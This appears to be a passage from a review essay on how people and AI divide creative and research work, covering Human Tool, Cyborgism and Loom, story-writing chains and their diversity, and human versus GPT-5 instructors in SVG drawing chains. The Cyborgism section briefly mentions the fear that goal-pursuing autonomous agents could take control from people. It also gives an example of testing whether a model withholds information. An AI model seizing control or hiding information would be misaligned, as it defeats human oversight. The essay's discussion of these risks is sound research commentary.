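That is closer to what people reported in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026), though they had not chosen it on principle. The researchers interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work such as writing and programming. They wanted to know whether people and AI develop a transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets a team send each question to the right member.

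The interviewees had learned what the AI was good at, but the AI had little information about them. It could pick up their background during a conversation but lost it when they opened a new one, which one person compared to a restart. The interviewees also had to start every exchange themselves. One called the AI "very passive" and said it only reacted to what he gave it. Others compared it to an employee, an assistant or a service provider. Human colleagues came to them with questions and disagreed with them.

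Both studies can be right, because the interviewees were describing tools that wait for a request, whereas Tang and her co-authors instructed a model to take the lead and gave it a profile of the user. Passivity therefore seems to come more from how companies set up their assistants than from a limit of the models. Meske and colleagues don't say when they held the interviews, and some assistants now remember details between conversations, so part of the complaint may be out of date. Interviews with fourteen regular users also can't show how common the experience is.

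Another reason the interviewees stayed in charge was that they did not trust the AI to supply facts. They trusted it to polish text whose content they had already checked, but they verified what it told them. Human Tool does not remove this reason, because an agent that asks good questions can still be wrong about a flight or a source.

### Missing context, mismatched parts and unclear ownership

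A worker who receives one piece of a job may not know enough about the rest. In Soylent, this happened even though the Fix workers could see the whole paragraph. Proofreaders who had never heard of a GUI (graphical user interface) could not tell that the author meant the plural. Others removed triple dashes that an author used deliberately, or the phrase "In this paper we argue that", which academic readers expect. These workers didn't know the subject or the author's intentions, and more of the text might not have told them. Extra instructions don't always help either. One of the crowd studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and her co-authors reviewed found that a user's guidance helped when it came early and the work was poor, but did harm when it came late or the work was already good.

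Human Tool largely avoids this problem because the agent calls the same person who wants the trip or the story. Alice knows her own budget, and the agent has to ask her for it. The problem would return if an agent used Human Cards to find a colleague. A colleague chosen to review 40 lines of code because of a label and a free afternoon would be in much the same position as a Mechanical Turk worker.

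Parts that are fine separately may also fail to fit together. In the technical text, Soylent sent two passages of the same sentence to different workers. One cut a phrase in brackets and the other cut a main phrase, so the results did not match. When Fix workers voted to remove a passage, nobody was assigned to correct the capitalization and punctuation around the gap. It is hard to tell how common mismatches were because the researchers graded the 126 suggestions for grammar one at a time. Kittur adds that the method has trouble with changes to large areas of text, or to separate passages that depend on each other.

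But this may be a weakness of fixed procedures more than of machine coordination in general. Soylent's software could count votes and add up lengths, but unlike a language model, it couldn't read the paragraph. In the Human Tool experiment, many of the travel constraints applied to the whole plan, such as staying within the total budget and never repeating a restaurant, and plans scored higher when the agent coordinated. These sessions lasted 15 minutes, so they don't show whether an agent could keep a 200-page report consistent.

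The evidence on ownership is more mixed. Research on crowds that share a document has found people waiting for others to do the work, or so wary of changing someone else's text that too little gets done. Soylent avoids this by giving each person a small, separate task. The writer legally owns the text and decides which edits to keep. However, when people typed their own requests to the crowd, 88 per cent of the responses showed that the worker had understood, but only 71 per cent were flawless. Bernstein and his co-authors warned that users might overlook the small mistakes in the rest.

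Human Tool asks the person for decisions, permission and final approval, so someone is always formally responsible for the result. Yet some participants said that its strong guidance "carried" them along, and Tang and her co-authors suggest adding checkpoints to give users more control. Bainbridge's plant operators were also formally responsible for a process that a machine ran, and they found that process hard to judge. The Human Tool experiment measured the quality of the plans and how people felt about making them, but did not test whether the person approving a plan would notice a planted error.

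## Cyborgism: a person steers and selects among machine drafts

In Cyborgism, the person plans the work, whereas in Human Tool an agent plans it and calls on a person when it needs one. Two researchers writing as NicholasKees and janus proposed Cyborgism in 2023 to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The person sets the goal, chooses which line of thought to follow and decides when to stop, while a language model supplies many different continuations of the text. The person is thus coordinator and critic, and the model generates most of the words.

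### The case against research agents

OpenAI had recently published a plan for AI systems to take over more and more alignment research while people mostly supervised. NicholasKees and janus thought the language models of the time were badly suited to this because they strayed from the goal, became incoherent over long documents, had no information about their situation beyond the text they were given, and produced work of very uneven quality.

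Developers could repair these faults, but a model that pursued a goal steadily and understood its circumstances would be the kind of autonomous agent that the two researchers feared might one day take control from people. Building better research assistants would bring that danger closer. The researchers also expected agents to be of little use until shortly before they became dangerous, leaving little time to benefit from them. They had the same worry about an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, because it would need most of an agent's abilities to answer hard questions well.

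"Cyborgism" proposed using the models as they were. A model that changes direction easily can follow any line of thought it is given, and one with no memory of earlier attempts can start a problem afresh. Uneven quality is a serious fault in a public assistant, whose developer has to worry about its worst answers, but it matters much less to someone who keeps the best of ten drafts. The person supplies the goals, the memory and the knowledge of the real world. The term "cyborg" here means a person and a model working together in this way, with only the person's preferences directing the work.

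### One session in Loom

Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, which janus had built for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *OpenLoom*, a later standard for such tools, traces the idea to *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), which describes a writing program that arranges a model's outputs as a tree.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs from the same opening therefore produce different texts. An ordinary chat window shows only one text, while Loom keeps every text generated as a branch.

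Suppose a researcher wants ways to test whether a model is withholding information. She writes the opening of an imaginary discussion in which an expert is about to propose a test, and asks for five continuations. In the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a note-taking program, she presses Ctrl+Space and the plugin adds each continuation as a separate branch.

She reads all five. The first repeats her opening, and the second turns into a story about a submarine. The third and fourth suggest asking the model directly. The fifth suggests asking about a document the model has seen, without revealing that the researchers have seen it too. She deletes the first two, leaves the next two on the tree in case she needs them, and carries on from the fifth. That draft ends by claiming that the test always works, so she cuts that sentence, types "The test would fail if" and asks for five more continuations.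 If this line of thought leads nowhere after a page, she can go back to the fourth branch.

After the opening, she has typed only five words. Similarly, janus usually reached the next branching point within a paragraph. The number of continuations at each point depended on the situation, from fewer than five on average to more than 100. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest path had about 300.

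Selection alone can strongly influence a text. Someone who chooses among four continuations 20 times picks one of about a trillion possible paths (4²⁰). All of those paths come from the model, though, so a person who wants something the model is unlikely to produce still has to write it.

Reynolds and McDonell tried their program on five users, three of whom reported a new sense of creative freedom. They also found that when the program made it easy to generate text but hard to edit or rearrange it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output, as if they were playing a text adventure game. In response, the designers worked on easier editing, notes kept outside the tree, and ways to merge branches.

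There is even less evidence that Loom helps with research. According to janus, GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment, and the main benefit of using it so much was understanding better how language models behave.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text. Companies usually train it further to make it an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. NicholasKees and janus preferred base models because they thought this further training narrowed the range of what a model would write and gave it something more like goals of its own, which would compete with the person's.

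This loss of variety is called mode collapse. Gwern.net's page on *mode collapse* gives the example of models that won't write unrhymed poems. It adds that the temperature setting, which normally controls how random the output is, stops being useful. In Loom, a collapsed model might produce five nearly identical branches.

Developers often want an assistant's answers to vary little. If a model gives a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true, it should tell users "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five. But this consistency is unhelpful to someone who wants to choose among several answers.

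RLHF may contribute less to mode collapse than janus first thought. The essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* described the problem in text-davinci-002, but a later correction says OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI had instead trained it on highly rated samples, and that some RLHF models produce more varied output than base models.

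*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models concentrate probability on a smaller set of texts than base models do and are worse at predicting text in general. It suggests that this concentration also helps them plan long documents. A tuned model may therefore be better for writing up an idea, even if a base model is better for finding one. Some cyborgists combined the two this way, generating many branches with a base model and developing the promising ones with a tuned model.

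### How much selection adds

A simple calculation shows what a person can gain by choosing among drafts. Suppose the person scores N independent drafts, and that quality and score are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and they have a correlation r. If r is 1, the person ranks the drafts perfectly, and if r is 0, the scores say nothing about quality. A draft that scores z standard deviations above average can be expected to be r × z standard deviations above average in quality. If m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers, then choosing the draft with the best score gives

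expected gain = r × m(N) standard deviations of quality

Chen and Tyler (1999) showed that m(N) is close to Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. The table uses r = 0.5 and assumes each draft takes a minute to read.

| Drafts | Expected best score, m(N) | Gain in quality | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 4 minutes |
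| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 100 minutes |

Going from one draft to four adds about 0.17 standard deviations for each extra minute of reading, while going from 10 to 100 adds about 0.005. Few texts would be worth the last hour and a half of reading.

Better judgement often helps more than extra drafts. A person whose scores correlate with quality at 0.8 gains 0.82 from four drafts, more than the person in the table gains from ten. If reading 100 drafts in a hurry lowered the correlation to 0.25, the gain would be only 0.63, less than from reading ten carefully.

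The chosen draft will also tend to look better than it is. If scores correlate with quality at r = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 above. This gap grows with the number of drafts.

Branching by paragraph, as Loom allows, uses reading time better than asking for whole drafts. Suppose a page has five paragraphs whose qualities are independent and simply add up. Choosing the best of four pages takes the same reading as choosing the best of four versions of each paragraph in turn, 20 paragraphs in all. With r = 0.5, choosing whole pages raises the page's total quality by about 1.15 standard deviations of a single paragraph's quality, because good and bad paragraphs on the same page partly cancel out. Choosing paragraph by paragraph raises it by about 2.6. The real advantage is probably smaller,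 since paragraphs depend on one another and an excellent opening can be hard to continue well.

The formula also shows when a base model is worth using. Suppose its drafts average 50 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 12, while a tuned model's drafts average 60 with a standard deviation of 4. At r = 0.5, a person has to read about 100 drafts from each model before their pick from the base model is expected to be as good as their pick from the tuned one. At r = 0.8, they have to read about 11 from each. So base models suit people who are good at recognizing quality and have time to read many drafts.

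Base models also suit some kinds of writing better than others. A story can still work after an odd turn, but one false claim can ruin a scientific paper, and a base model that has just made an error is more likely to make another. Some cyborgists admitted that technical alignment research is probably more like the scientific paper. This is a difficulty for cyborgism, which was designed to help with that research, although there is more room for variation in the early search for ideas than in the final proof or experiment.

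### Three objections

Some readers of the proposal doubted that only the person steers. The model determines which continuations the person sees, and the person accepts many small choices in each paragraph without considering them separately. A base model can also write in the voice of a character with goals, and those goals affect the text. One critic argued that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control.

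A defender replied that the point was to find ways to keep people in control, and that delegating work to agents gives up more control. Seeing many continuations at once also made it obvious to janus that each was arbitrary, which made each less persuasive. This probably reduces anchoring, since a person who sees five openings knows there are alternatives to any one of them, but it doesn't help when all five share the same mistaken assumption.

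Another objection was that the person becomes the slow step. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share f of the work is done instantly, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Handing over half of the work can at most double the speed, and handing over 90 per cent can at most multiply it by ten. One critic expected cyborgism to speed up research by less than 50 per cent, which is the limit if the model does one third of the work. The person still has to read the drafts, and each extra draft adds to the reading.

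The proposers hoped mainly for new kinds of thinking, and Amdahl's law doesn't apply to work that nobody could do before. But they gave few examples of such work. One supporter conceded that agents working alone would eventually do better, and argued only that good tools could keep people useful for longer.

NicholasKees and janus worried most that the tools would also help researchers who make AI more powerful. Even a tool that left all the decisions to people would record those decisions, and it would be tempting to train a model on the record to make them instead. They hoped that Loom would help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment depends more on verbal argument and capabilities more on quick experiments. They also suggested avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access and, if necessary, abandoning the project. They admitted that such barriers would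 work less well as the tools became more useful, which is a serious weakness in the plan.

### After agents improved

Loom has probably had too few users so far to do much harm or good. Groups at two training programmes for alignment researchers took up cyborgism in 2023, but the Obsidian plugin, *Loom* (celeste, 2023), had only 6,302 downloads by February 2026, nine of them in the most recent week. Some of the downloads were probably updates, since the plugin had gone through 59 versions.

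AI companies have since built the agents that the proposal warned against, and these now write software and work on mathematical problems. The claim that language models make poor research assistants was about the models of 2023 and no longer holds up well, but the claim that capable agents are dangerous does not depend on it. Some people who still discuss these ideas no longer find it useful to contrast agents with models that only simulate text, because a model can simulate a character that behaves as an agent.

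The tree interface has lasted better than the preference for base models. Some newer looms work with tuned models such as Claude and Gemini, so people can branch and compare conversations with an ordinary assistant.

### Shape, observe, stir and select

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, make the same complaint about tuned models but propose a different remedy. They argue that language models tend to agree, smooth over conflict and settle tension too early, so a person who wants interesting work has to keep disrupting them. They compare the model to a potter's clay and describe the person's work as shaping, observing, stirring and selecting.

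Their program for trying this out is also called Loom, but it is separate from janus's. The author shapes a story by describing the setting and giving each character a personality, goals, flaws and secrets. A different AI agent plays each character, and the author watches them talk to one another. To stir, the author types an event that all the characters perceive, such as "The power goes out". To select, the author compares branches of the story side by side and continues one of them.

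Suppose two sisters argue over a will that one of them has hidden, and they forgive each other after six lines. The author could go back to the fourth line and create two branches, one where the family lawyer arrives early and another where the will falls out of a coat. The characters' memories also make the story somewhat less predictable. Each character remembers the last five messages, but keeps older ones only if a language model rates them as emotionally significant, so a sister might remember an insult long after forgetting what caused it.

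In janus's Loom, the person mostly chooses between versions of the next passage, while here they mostly change the conditions that produce it, which is closer to coordinating than to judging. Andersson and Elmqvist think this is a better use of people than checking whether an AI's answers are correct. They cite the higher average that Vaccaro and colleagues found for creation tasks as a gain from combining people and AI, although the interval around that average includes zero.

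They report no study of writers using their Loom. They would judge such a system mainly by whether authors get better at directing it and feel they understand the creative problem more deeply, and they call the finished story the least important result. But an author can meet both criteria and still produce a dull story. To find out whether stirring is worth the effort, someone would have to compare the resulting stories with ones whose authors asked a model for four endings and picked the best.

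## Story-writing chains: one person placed at each stage

An author who asks a model for four endings and picks the best wants one good story, but an editor who receives 500 stories from authors using the same model may find that many of them are alike. Researchers call it homogenisation when works by different people who use the same model grow more similar.

### The creativity-diversity trade-off

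The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people were asked to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had received help.

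Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher than unaided writers for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness. Usefulness covered how well the story suited its readers and how likely a publisher would be to develop it. The ideas most helped writers who had done badly on a short creativity test, and made little difference to those who had done well.

The assisted stories were also more alike. To measure this, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about 11% of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. Assisted stories were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on them.

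Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* later pooled six results on diversity, from 1,017 participants in four studies, and found that people with AI produced less diverse ideas than people without it (g = −0.86, −1.33 to −0.40). *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites similar evidence that human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did.

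### Six stages and one human role

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people wrote and a model supplied ideas. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested chains in which a model did most of the work and people took only one role. Each story went through six stages: Plan, Write, Review, Revise, then Review and Revise again. The planner sketched the characters and central conflict, the writer turned the plan into a story, the reviewer suggested improvements, and the reviser rewrote the text. A separate contributor did each step, as in Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify.

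People did every stage in the all-human chains, and GPT-4 Turbo did every stage in the all-AI chains. In the other four conditions, called Human Plan, Human Write, Human Review and Human Revise, people did the named stage and the model did the rest. Every condition used the same four writing prompts, with six chains planned for each prompt, or 24 per condition.

Each of the 333 writers had up to 20 minutes for their stage. Li and her co-authors collected 467 stories and discarded 40 because a contributor had admitted using AI, text had appeared without any typing, several people had submitted the same story, or the story built on one of these contributions. The remaining 427 stories count drafts and revisions separately, and include only 137 complete chains of a draft and two revisions.

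Another 227 people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7, with four raters for each story. The raters didn't know which stages a person had done. A story's diversity score was one minus its average embedding similarity to the other stories from the same prompt, condition and round, so six identical stories would all score zero. If a story's similarities to five others are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and its diversity is 0.3.

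### The final stories

| Stages done by people | Complete chains | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 4.35 (4.09 to 4.62) | 0.53 (0.51 to 0.56) |
| None | 24 | 5.10 (4.97 to 5.24) | 0.19 (0.18 to 0.20) |
| Plan | 24 | about 4.97 | 0.358 (0.335 to 0.382) |
| Write | 22 | between 4.54 and about 5.17 | 0.278 (0.266 to 0.293) |
| Both reviews | 24 | 5.33 (5.08 to 5.59) | 0.214 (0.201 to 0.227) |
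| Both revisions | 22 | 4.54 (4.09 to 4.97) | 0.401 (0.377 to 0.424) |

The brackets show 95 per cent intervals. The figures in the top two rows appear to average the drafts and both revisions, while those in the other rows describe final versions. Li and colleagues plot the creativity of Human Plan and Human Write but don't give the numbers, so the table uses values worked back from their utility function, which is explained below. One sentence in their results attributes the diversity of 0.401 to Human Review, but that value belongs to Human Revise.

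The first two rows show the trade-off again. The all-AI stories scored higher for creativity but were much more alike. Having people plan, draft or revise made the final stories significantly more diverse than the all-AI ones, though still less diverse than the all-human ones. Having people review made no significant difference to diversity.

The amount of human participation varied across these four conditions, although the paper describes it as fixed. Human Review and Human Revise used two human contributions per chain, while Human Plan and Human Write used one. Human Plan therefore produced nearly as much diversity as Human Revise while using half as many human contributions.

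### Why a plan outlasts a draft

Li and her co-authors had another model, Grok 4.6, label the changes to narrative elements in the all-human and all-AI chains. A narrative element was anything whose removal would change a one-clause summary of the story. Introducing new elements was common in both, accounting for 51 per cent of the labelled changes by people and 37 per cent of those by the model. People also removed elements (14 per cent) or changed their identity or purpose (8 per cent). The model mostly reworded elements (44 per cent) or added detail to them (10 per cent).

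One human draft ended by implying that a character called Jackie falls from a cliff. A later reviser cut that ending and had another character catch her. The model's revisers made smaller changes, such as replacing "rendering her unseen" with "shielding her from the eyes". The model's plots also recurred in separate chains. In two of them, a researcher who has lost his daughter treats a conscious AI as compensation.

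This may explain why human plans had a more lasting effect than human drafts. A plan sets the plot, which the model rarely changes. Someone who drafts from a machine's plan starts with a plot that probably resembles those in other chains, and more of their contribution is in the wording, which the model then rewrites twice.

The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. The drafts in Human Plan and Human Write did not differ significantly in diversity. By the final version, diversity had fallen by 0.04 in Human Plan and 0.076 in Human Write, and the difference between them was significant. But judging by the averages, about half of the final gap was probably already there in the drafts, and the intervals for the two declines overlap slightly.

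Human reviewers could only make suggestions, which the model could ignore. Li and her co-authors say it mostly did. That is plausible, but the labelling covered no chains in which the model revised a story after a human review. Human revisers could change the text themselves, and they worked in the last stage, so nobody could overwrite their changes. They raised diversity by 0.23 between the draft and the final version, although people often anchor on a machine's draft, as happens with advertising copy.

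### How much diversity is worth

The best role for a person depends on how much diversity matters. To compare the roles, Li and her co-authors defined the utility of each condition as

U = u × Z_div + (1 − u) × Z_cre

where Z_div and Z_cre are its diversity and creativity, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and u is the weight on diversity. At u = 0 only creativity counts, and at u = 1 only diversity does.

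Of the four mixed conditions, Human Review has the highest utility when u is below 0.199, Human Plan when u is between 0.199 and 0.502, and Human Revise when u is above 0.502. Human Write does not have the highest utility at any value of u.

These crossing points and the published averages imply a creativity score of about 4.97 for Human Plan. They also imply that, at equal weights, 0.1 of diversity counts for as much as one point of creativity.

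Moving a person from reviewing to planning raises diversity by 0.144 and lowers creativity by about 0.36 points. If 0.1 of diversity counts as much as one creativity point, the gain in diversity is equivalent to 1.44 points. Planning is therefore better than reviewing when 1.44u > 0.36(1 − u), where u is the weight given to diversity, so u must be above 0.2. Moving the person from planning to revising raises diversity by only another 0.043, equivalent to 0.43 points, and lowers creativity by about 0.43 points. Revising is therefore better than planning only if diversity gets at least slightly more than half of the weight.

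An author publishing a single story has little reason to give diversity any weight, while an anthology editor might give it a lot. But the exchange rate depends on how much the scores varied in this experiment and may not match the trade-off an editor or reader would accept. For example, leaving out the all-human chains would reduce the spread of diversity scores, so each unit of diversity would count for more and both crossing points would fall.

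The researchers also added the contributors' enjoyment to the function, which changed the results only slightly. Reviewers enjoyed their task less than drafters did, but drafting became the best human role only when enjoyment had a very large weight.

### Did planning preserve creativity?

Li and colleagues conclude that human planning preserved the creativity of the all-AI stories and that human revision reduced it, but neither claim has strong support. Final creativity in Human Plan did not differ significantly from either the all-AI chains or the all-human chains, so by the same reasoning, planning could have kept creativity at the human level. Human Revise did not score significantly lower than the all-AI chains or any other mixed condition. Human Review was the only mixed condition that differed significantly from either baseline, and it scored higher than the all-human chains.

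The samples are too small to rule out a substantial loss. Judging by the intervals for Human Review and Human Revise, a comparison between two groups of this size has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points, while the gap between the all-AI and all-human averages was only 0.75. To show that planning preserves creativity, the researchers would need to decide what loss is too small to matter, then collect enough stories to exclude a larger one. If they chose 0.3 points and scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, they would need about 55 chains per condition just to reduce the margin of error to 0.3.

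The diversity results are much firmer. Nearly every final story in Human Plan, Human Write and Human Revise was more diverse than nearly every all-AI story. But these results come from only four prompts, and the scores are not independent because each depends on the other stories in its group.

The settings of GPT-4 Turbo may have exaggerated the benefit of human plans. The researchers used a fairly low temperature of 0.5 and a fixed seed, which makes a model's random choices repeatable. All six AI planners for a prompt started from the same request, so their plans were likely to be very similar. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and changed the seed for every call, the stories became more diverse, but still less diverse than the all-human ones. Giving the model different personas (short descriptions of people to imitate) had a similar effect. Li and her co-authors take this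 as support for their conclusions, but they did not compare human plans with deliberately varied machine plans. A designer who could get enough variety by changing the model's instructions might not need a human planner.

The writers and raters were not experts, and the researchers limit their claims to everyday writing. The creativity results might be considerably different with professionals. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a study in which professional writers judged stories by successful authors and by language models. The models' stories passed three to ten times fewer tests of creativity than the authors' stories.

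### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo also tend to write similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories from Reddit with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a model had written the first story, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91 per cent of the time. When a person had written it, they still chose the model's story over another person's in 73 per cent of judgements, though this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the most advanced models produce an average narrative, which is fairly close to many human stories but lacks what makes them different from one another.

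They also tried two common remedies. Telling models to write something as different as possible from all the earlier stories did little to improve overall diversity. Changing the temperature made a noticeable difference to only one of the models tested, a small one at an early stage of training.

Varying what the model contributes may work better. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, argue that Doshi and Hauser's stories converged because the AI ideas all came from the same kind of request. When Wan and Kalman ran one such request 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write plots as ten different personas, such as a technology-loving comedy fan from the Caribbean, and the similarity between different personas' plots was 83. The stories people wrote from these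 plots were as diverse as stories written unaided.

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) adds that identical prompts can make stories alike, as can the models' own tendencies. Identical prompts can't fully explain why the model's stories in the writing chains were less varied than people's, because people given the same prompts wrote much more varied stories.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the division of labour with newer models. People and Qwen3-235B divided the work of coming up with ideas, drafting and final editing for very short stories and scientific hypotheses. As in the earlier experiments, the model's help generally improved quality and reduced diversity. But diversity was higher when a person wrote the final text from the model's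 ideas than when the model wrote it from a person's ideas.

This seems to contradict the finding that people should plan, but the tasks differed. The model's ideas were phrases of three to five words, which left the person far more to invent than a plan of 100 words or more. The person also wrote the final text. In the writing chains, the model revised every human draft twice, and the arrangement in which people wrote last was also the most diverse of the four. In both experiments, then, the last writer strongly influenced diversity. It remains unclear whether a detailed human plan is better than a brief machine idea that a person develops.

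Nguyen and colleagues also asked three people to sort batches of 20 hypotheses into groups by idea, because embeddings can register a difference in wording even when the idea is the same. Hypotheses by unaided people fell into an average of 7.5 groups, and GPT-5.4's into 1.8. Those from a mixture of ten other models with varied personas fell into 7.2, and those that people wrote after seeing ideas from GPT-5.4 fell into 7.7. These results come from only two questions, but they suggest that designers can avoid much of the homogenisation either by varying the models and personas or by having people write the final text.

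The harm from copying one model also depends on how many people do it. Set the diversity of human answers at 1. On the embedding measure, GPT-5.4's answers scored 0.33. Suppose that a share x of people copy GPT-5.4, and that a copied answer differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other. Diversity then falls only when both answers in a randomly chosen pair are copies, which happens with probability x², so

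diversity = 1 − 0.67x²

If half of the people copy the model, this gives a diversity of 0.83. In another experiment by Nguyen and her co-authors, people could choose whether to accept GPT-5.4's answers. Half did, and the measured diversity was 0.84. If one person in ten copied the model, diversity would fall by less than 1 per cent, so an editor might not notice the decline until copying was common.

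## Drawing by code: who instructs and who selects

Anyone can judge how closely a drawing copies a picture, whereas stories have no correct version and researchers have to judge them by taste and variety. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used drawings meant to copy a picture to compare people with language models in two jobs, saying what to change and deciding whether the change was an improvement. Vibe coding means telling a model what a program should do and letting it write the code. They ran 20 experiments with 737 people, 120 of whom only rated drawings.

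### One chain of 15 rounds

The targets were ten pictures of animals generated by GPT-5. The copies had to be in SVG (scalable vector graphics), a language that describes a picture as code, for example by giving the position, size and colour of a circle.

Suppose the target is a picture of a giraffe. In round 1, an instructor describes the picture in words and GPT-5 writes the code for a first drawing. GPT-5 doesn't have access to the picture when it writes code, so all its information about this giraffe comes from the instructor. In round 2, another instructor sees the picture beside the drawing and types "make the neck longer", and GPT-5 edits the code.

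From round 3, a selector compares the newest drawing with the version it was meant to improve and keeps whichever looks more like the picture. The instructor then says how to improve that version. If the newest giraffe has a longer neck but the neck has come loose from the body, the selector can go back to the short-necked version and let the next instructor try again.

In the human-led chains, one person gave the instructions and made the selection in each round, and someone else usually took the next round. Forty-nine people completed 30 of these chains, three for each animal. In the AI-led chains, GPT-5 gave the instructions, made the selections and wrote the code. In both kinds of chain, the instructor acts as both critic and coordinator.

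Each of the 120 raters scored 175 drawings of one animal for likeness to the picture. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate drawings, on a scale from 1 ("completely dissimilar") to 7 ("identical"). If the human raters used the same scale, even the best arrangement averaged slightly less than 3 ("slightly similar").

Raters scored samples of the new drawings from every round, including drawings that the next selector would reject. The scores therefore measure the quality of each round's new drawings, which may be worse than the version the selectors had kept.

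### Four combinations of instructor and selector

The human-led and AI-led chains started with almost equal scores. By the last round, the human-led drawings scored 1.01 points higher. They had improved by about 23 per cent, while the AI-led ones had got worse.

To separate the two jobs, Hu and colleagues also ran chains in which a person instructed and GPT-5 selected, chains with the roles reversed, and chains with no selector, where every edit went through to the next round. The table gives average likeness in rounds 13 to 15. The scores for the all-human and all-AI chains come from subtracting the differences the paper reports.

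| Instructor | Human selector | AI selector | No selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | 2.27 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

When GPT-5 instructed, replacing an AI selector with a human one raised the score by 0.59. When a person instructed, the same replacement lowered it by 0.18, which could easily be chance. The paper's effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 in the scores, so a comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of at least 0.23. An earlier version of the paper found almost no difference between human and AI selectors when people instructed. Human selectors therefore had a measurable advantage over AI ones only when GPT-5 gave the instructions.

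But human instructors did need a selector of some kind. The 23 per cent improvement implies that the human-led chains started at about 2.2. If the chains without a selector started at the same level, people's instructions achieved almost nothing in 15 rounds. A selector can undo a bad edit so that it wastes only one round, whereas otherwise every later instructor has to work from the damaged drawing.

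GPT-5's selections improved the results when humans gave the instructions, but not when GPT-5 did. Human selectors got better results from GPT-5's instructions, so those chains did contain drawings worth selecting. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 made the same mistakes when instructing and when selecting. A model that asks for softer fur because it rates softer fur as an improvement will probably also prefer the drawing with softer fur. People make different mistakes, so GPT-5 had a better chance of catching them.

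In the all-human chains, selectors accepted the newest drawing about 66 per cent of the time, or eight to nine lasting changes in the 13 rounds with a choice. Human selectors accepted only about 34 per cent of the drawings that followed GPT-5's instructions. Because they rejected most of these drawings, the ones they kept were probably better than the 2.27 in the table suggests.

GPT-5 accepted only about 38 per cent of the drawings that followed people's instructions, or about five lasting changes per chain. It rejected many edits that a human selector would probably have kept, yet the chains ended up at least as good. GPT-5 may have been rejecting small improvements that made little difference. Reluctance to change anything may also help, whatever the quality of the judgement behind it. A selector that rejected 62 per cent of edits at random would have distinguished these explanations,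 but Hu and colleagues didn't test one.

Some of this evidence is thin, since only ten chains combined an AI instructor with a human selector. The reported intervals also seem to be calculated as if the last three drawings in a chain were independent. Each is usually an edit of an earlier one, so the real uncertainty is greater. The gap between the all-human and all-AI chains is large enough to remain after correcting for this. The benefit of a human selector for an AI instructor would probably hold too, but only narrowly.

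### Why GPT-5 instructed badly

The human advantage doesn't depend on combining different people's ideas, even though each of the original human-led chains drew on many people while the AI-led chains used one model throughout. When Hu and colleagues had ten people work through three chains each by themselves, the results were nearly identical to the group's.

The length of GPT-5's instructions doesn't fully explain why its drawings got worse over the rounds. Its instructions averaged 755 words and people's averaged 18, but its drawings still got worse when the researchers limited it to 10, 20 or 30 words.

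The instructions also differed in content. People used the same practical words for every animal, such as "make", "body" and "head". GPT-5 used more descriptive words, such as "soft", and more words specific to one animal, such as "fur" for the cat. Even under the word limits, its instructions for a given animal had an average embedding similarity of 0.64 to 0.76, compared with 0.40 for people's. People asked for different things as the drawing changed, while GPT-5 kept giving much the same description of the target, which doesn't show the code-writing model which part of the current drawing is wrong.

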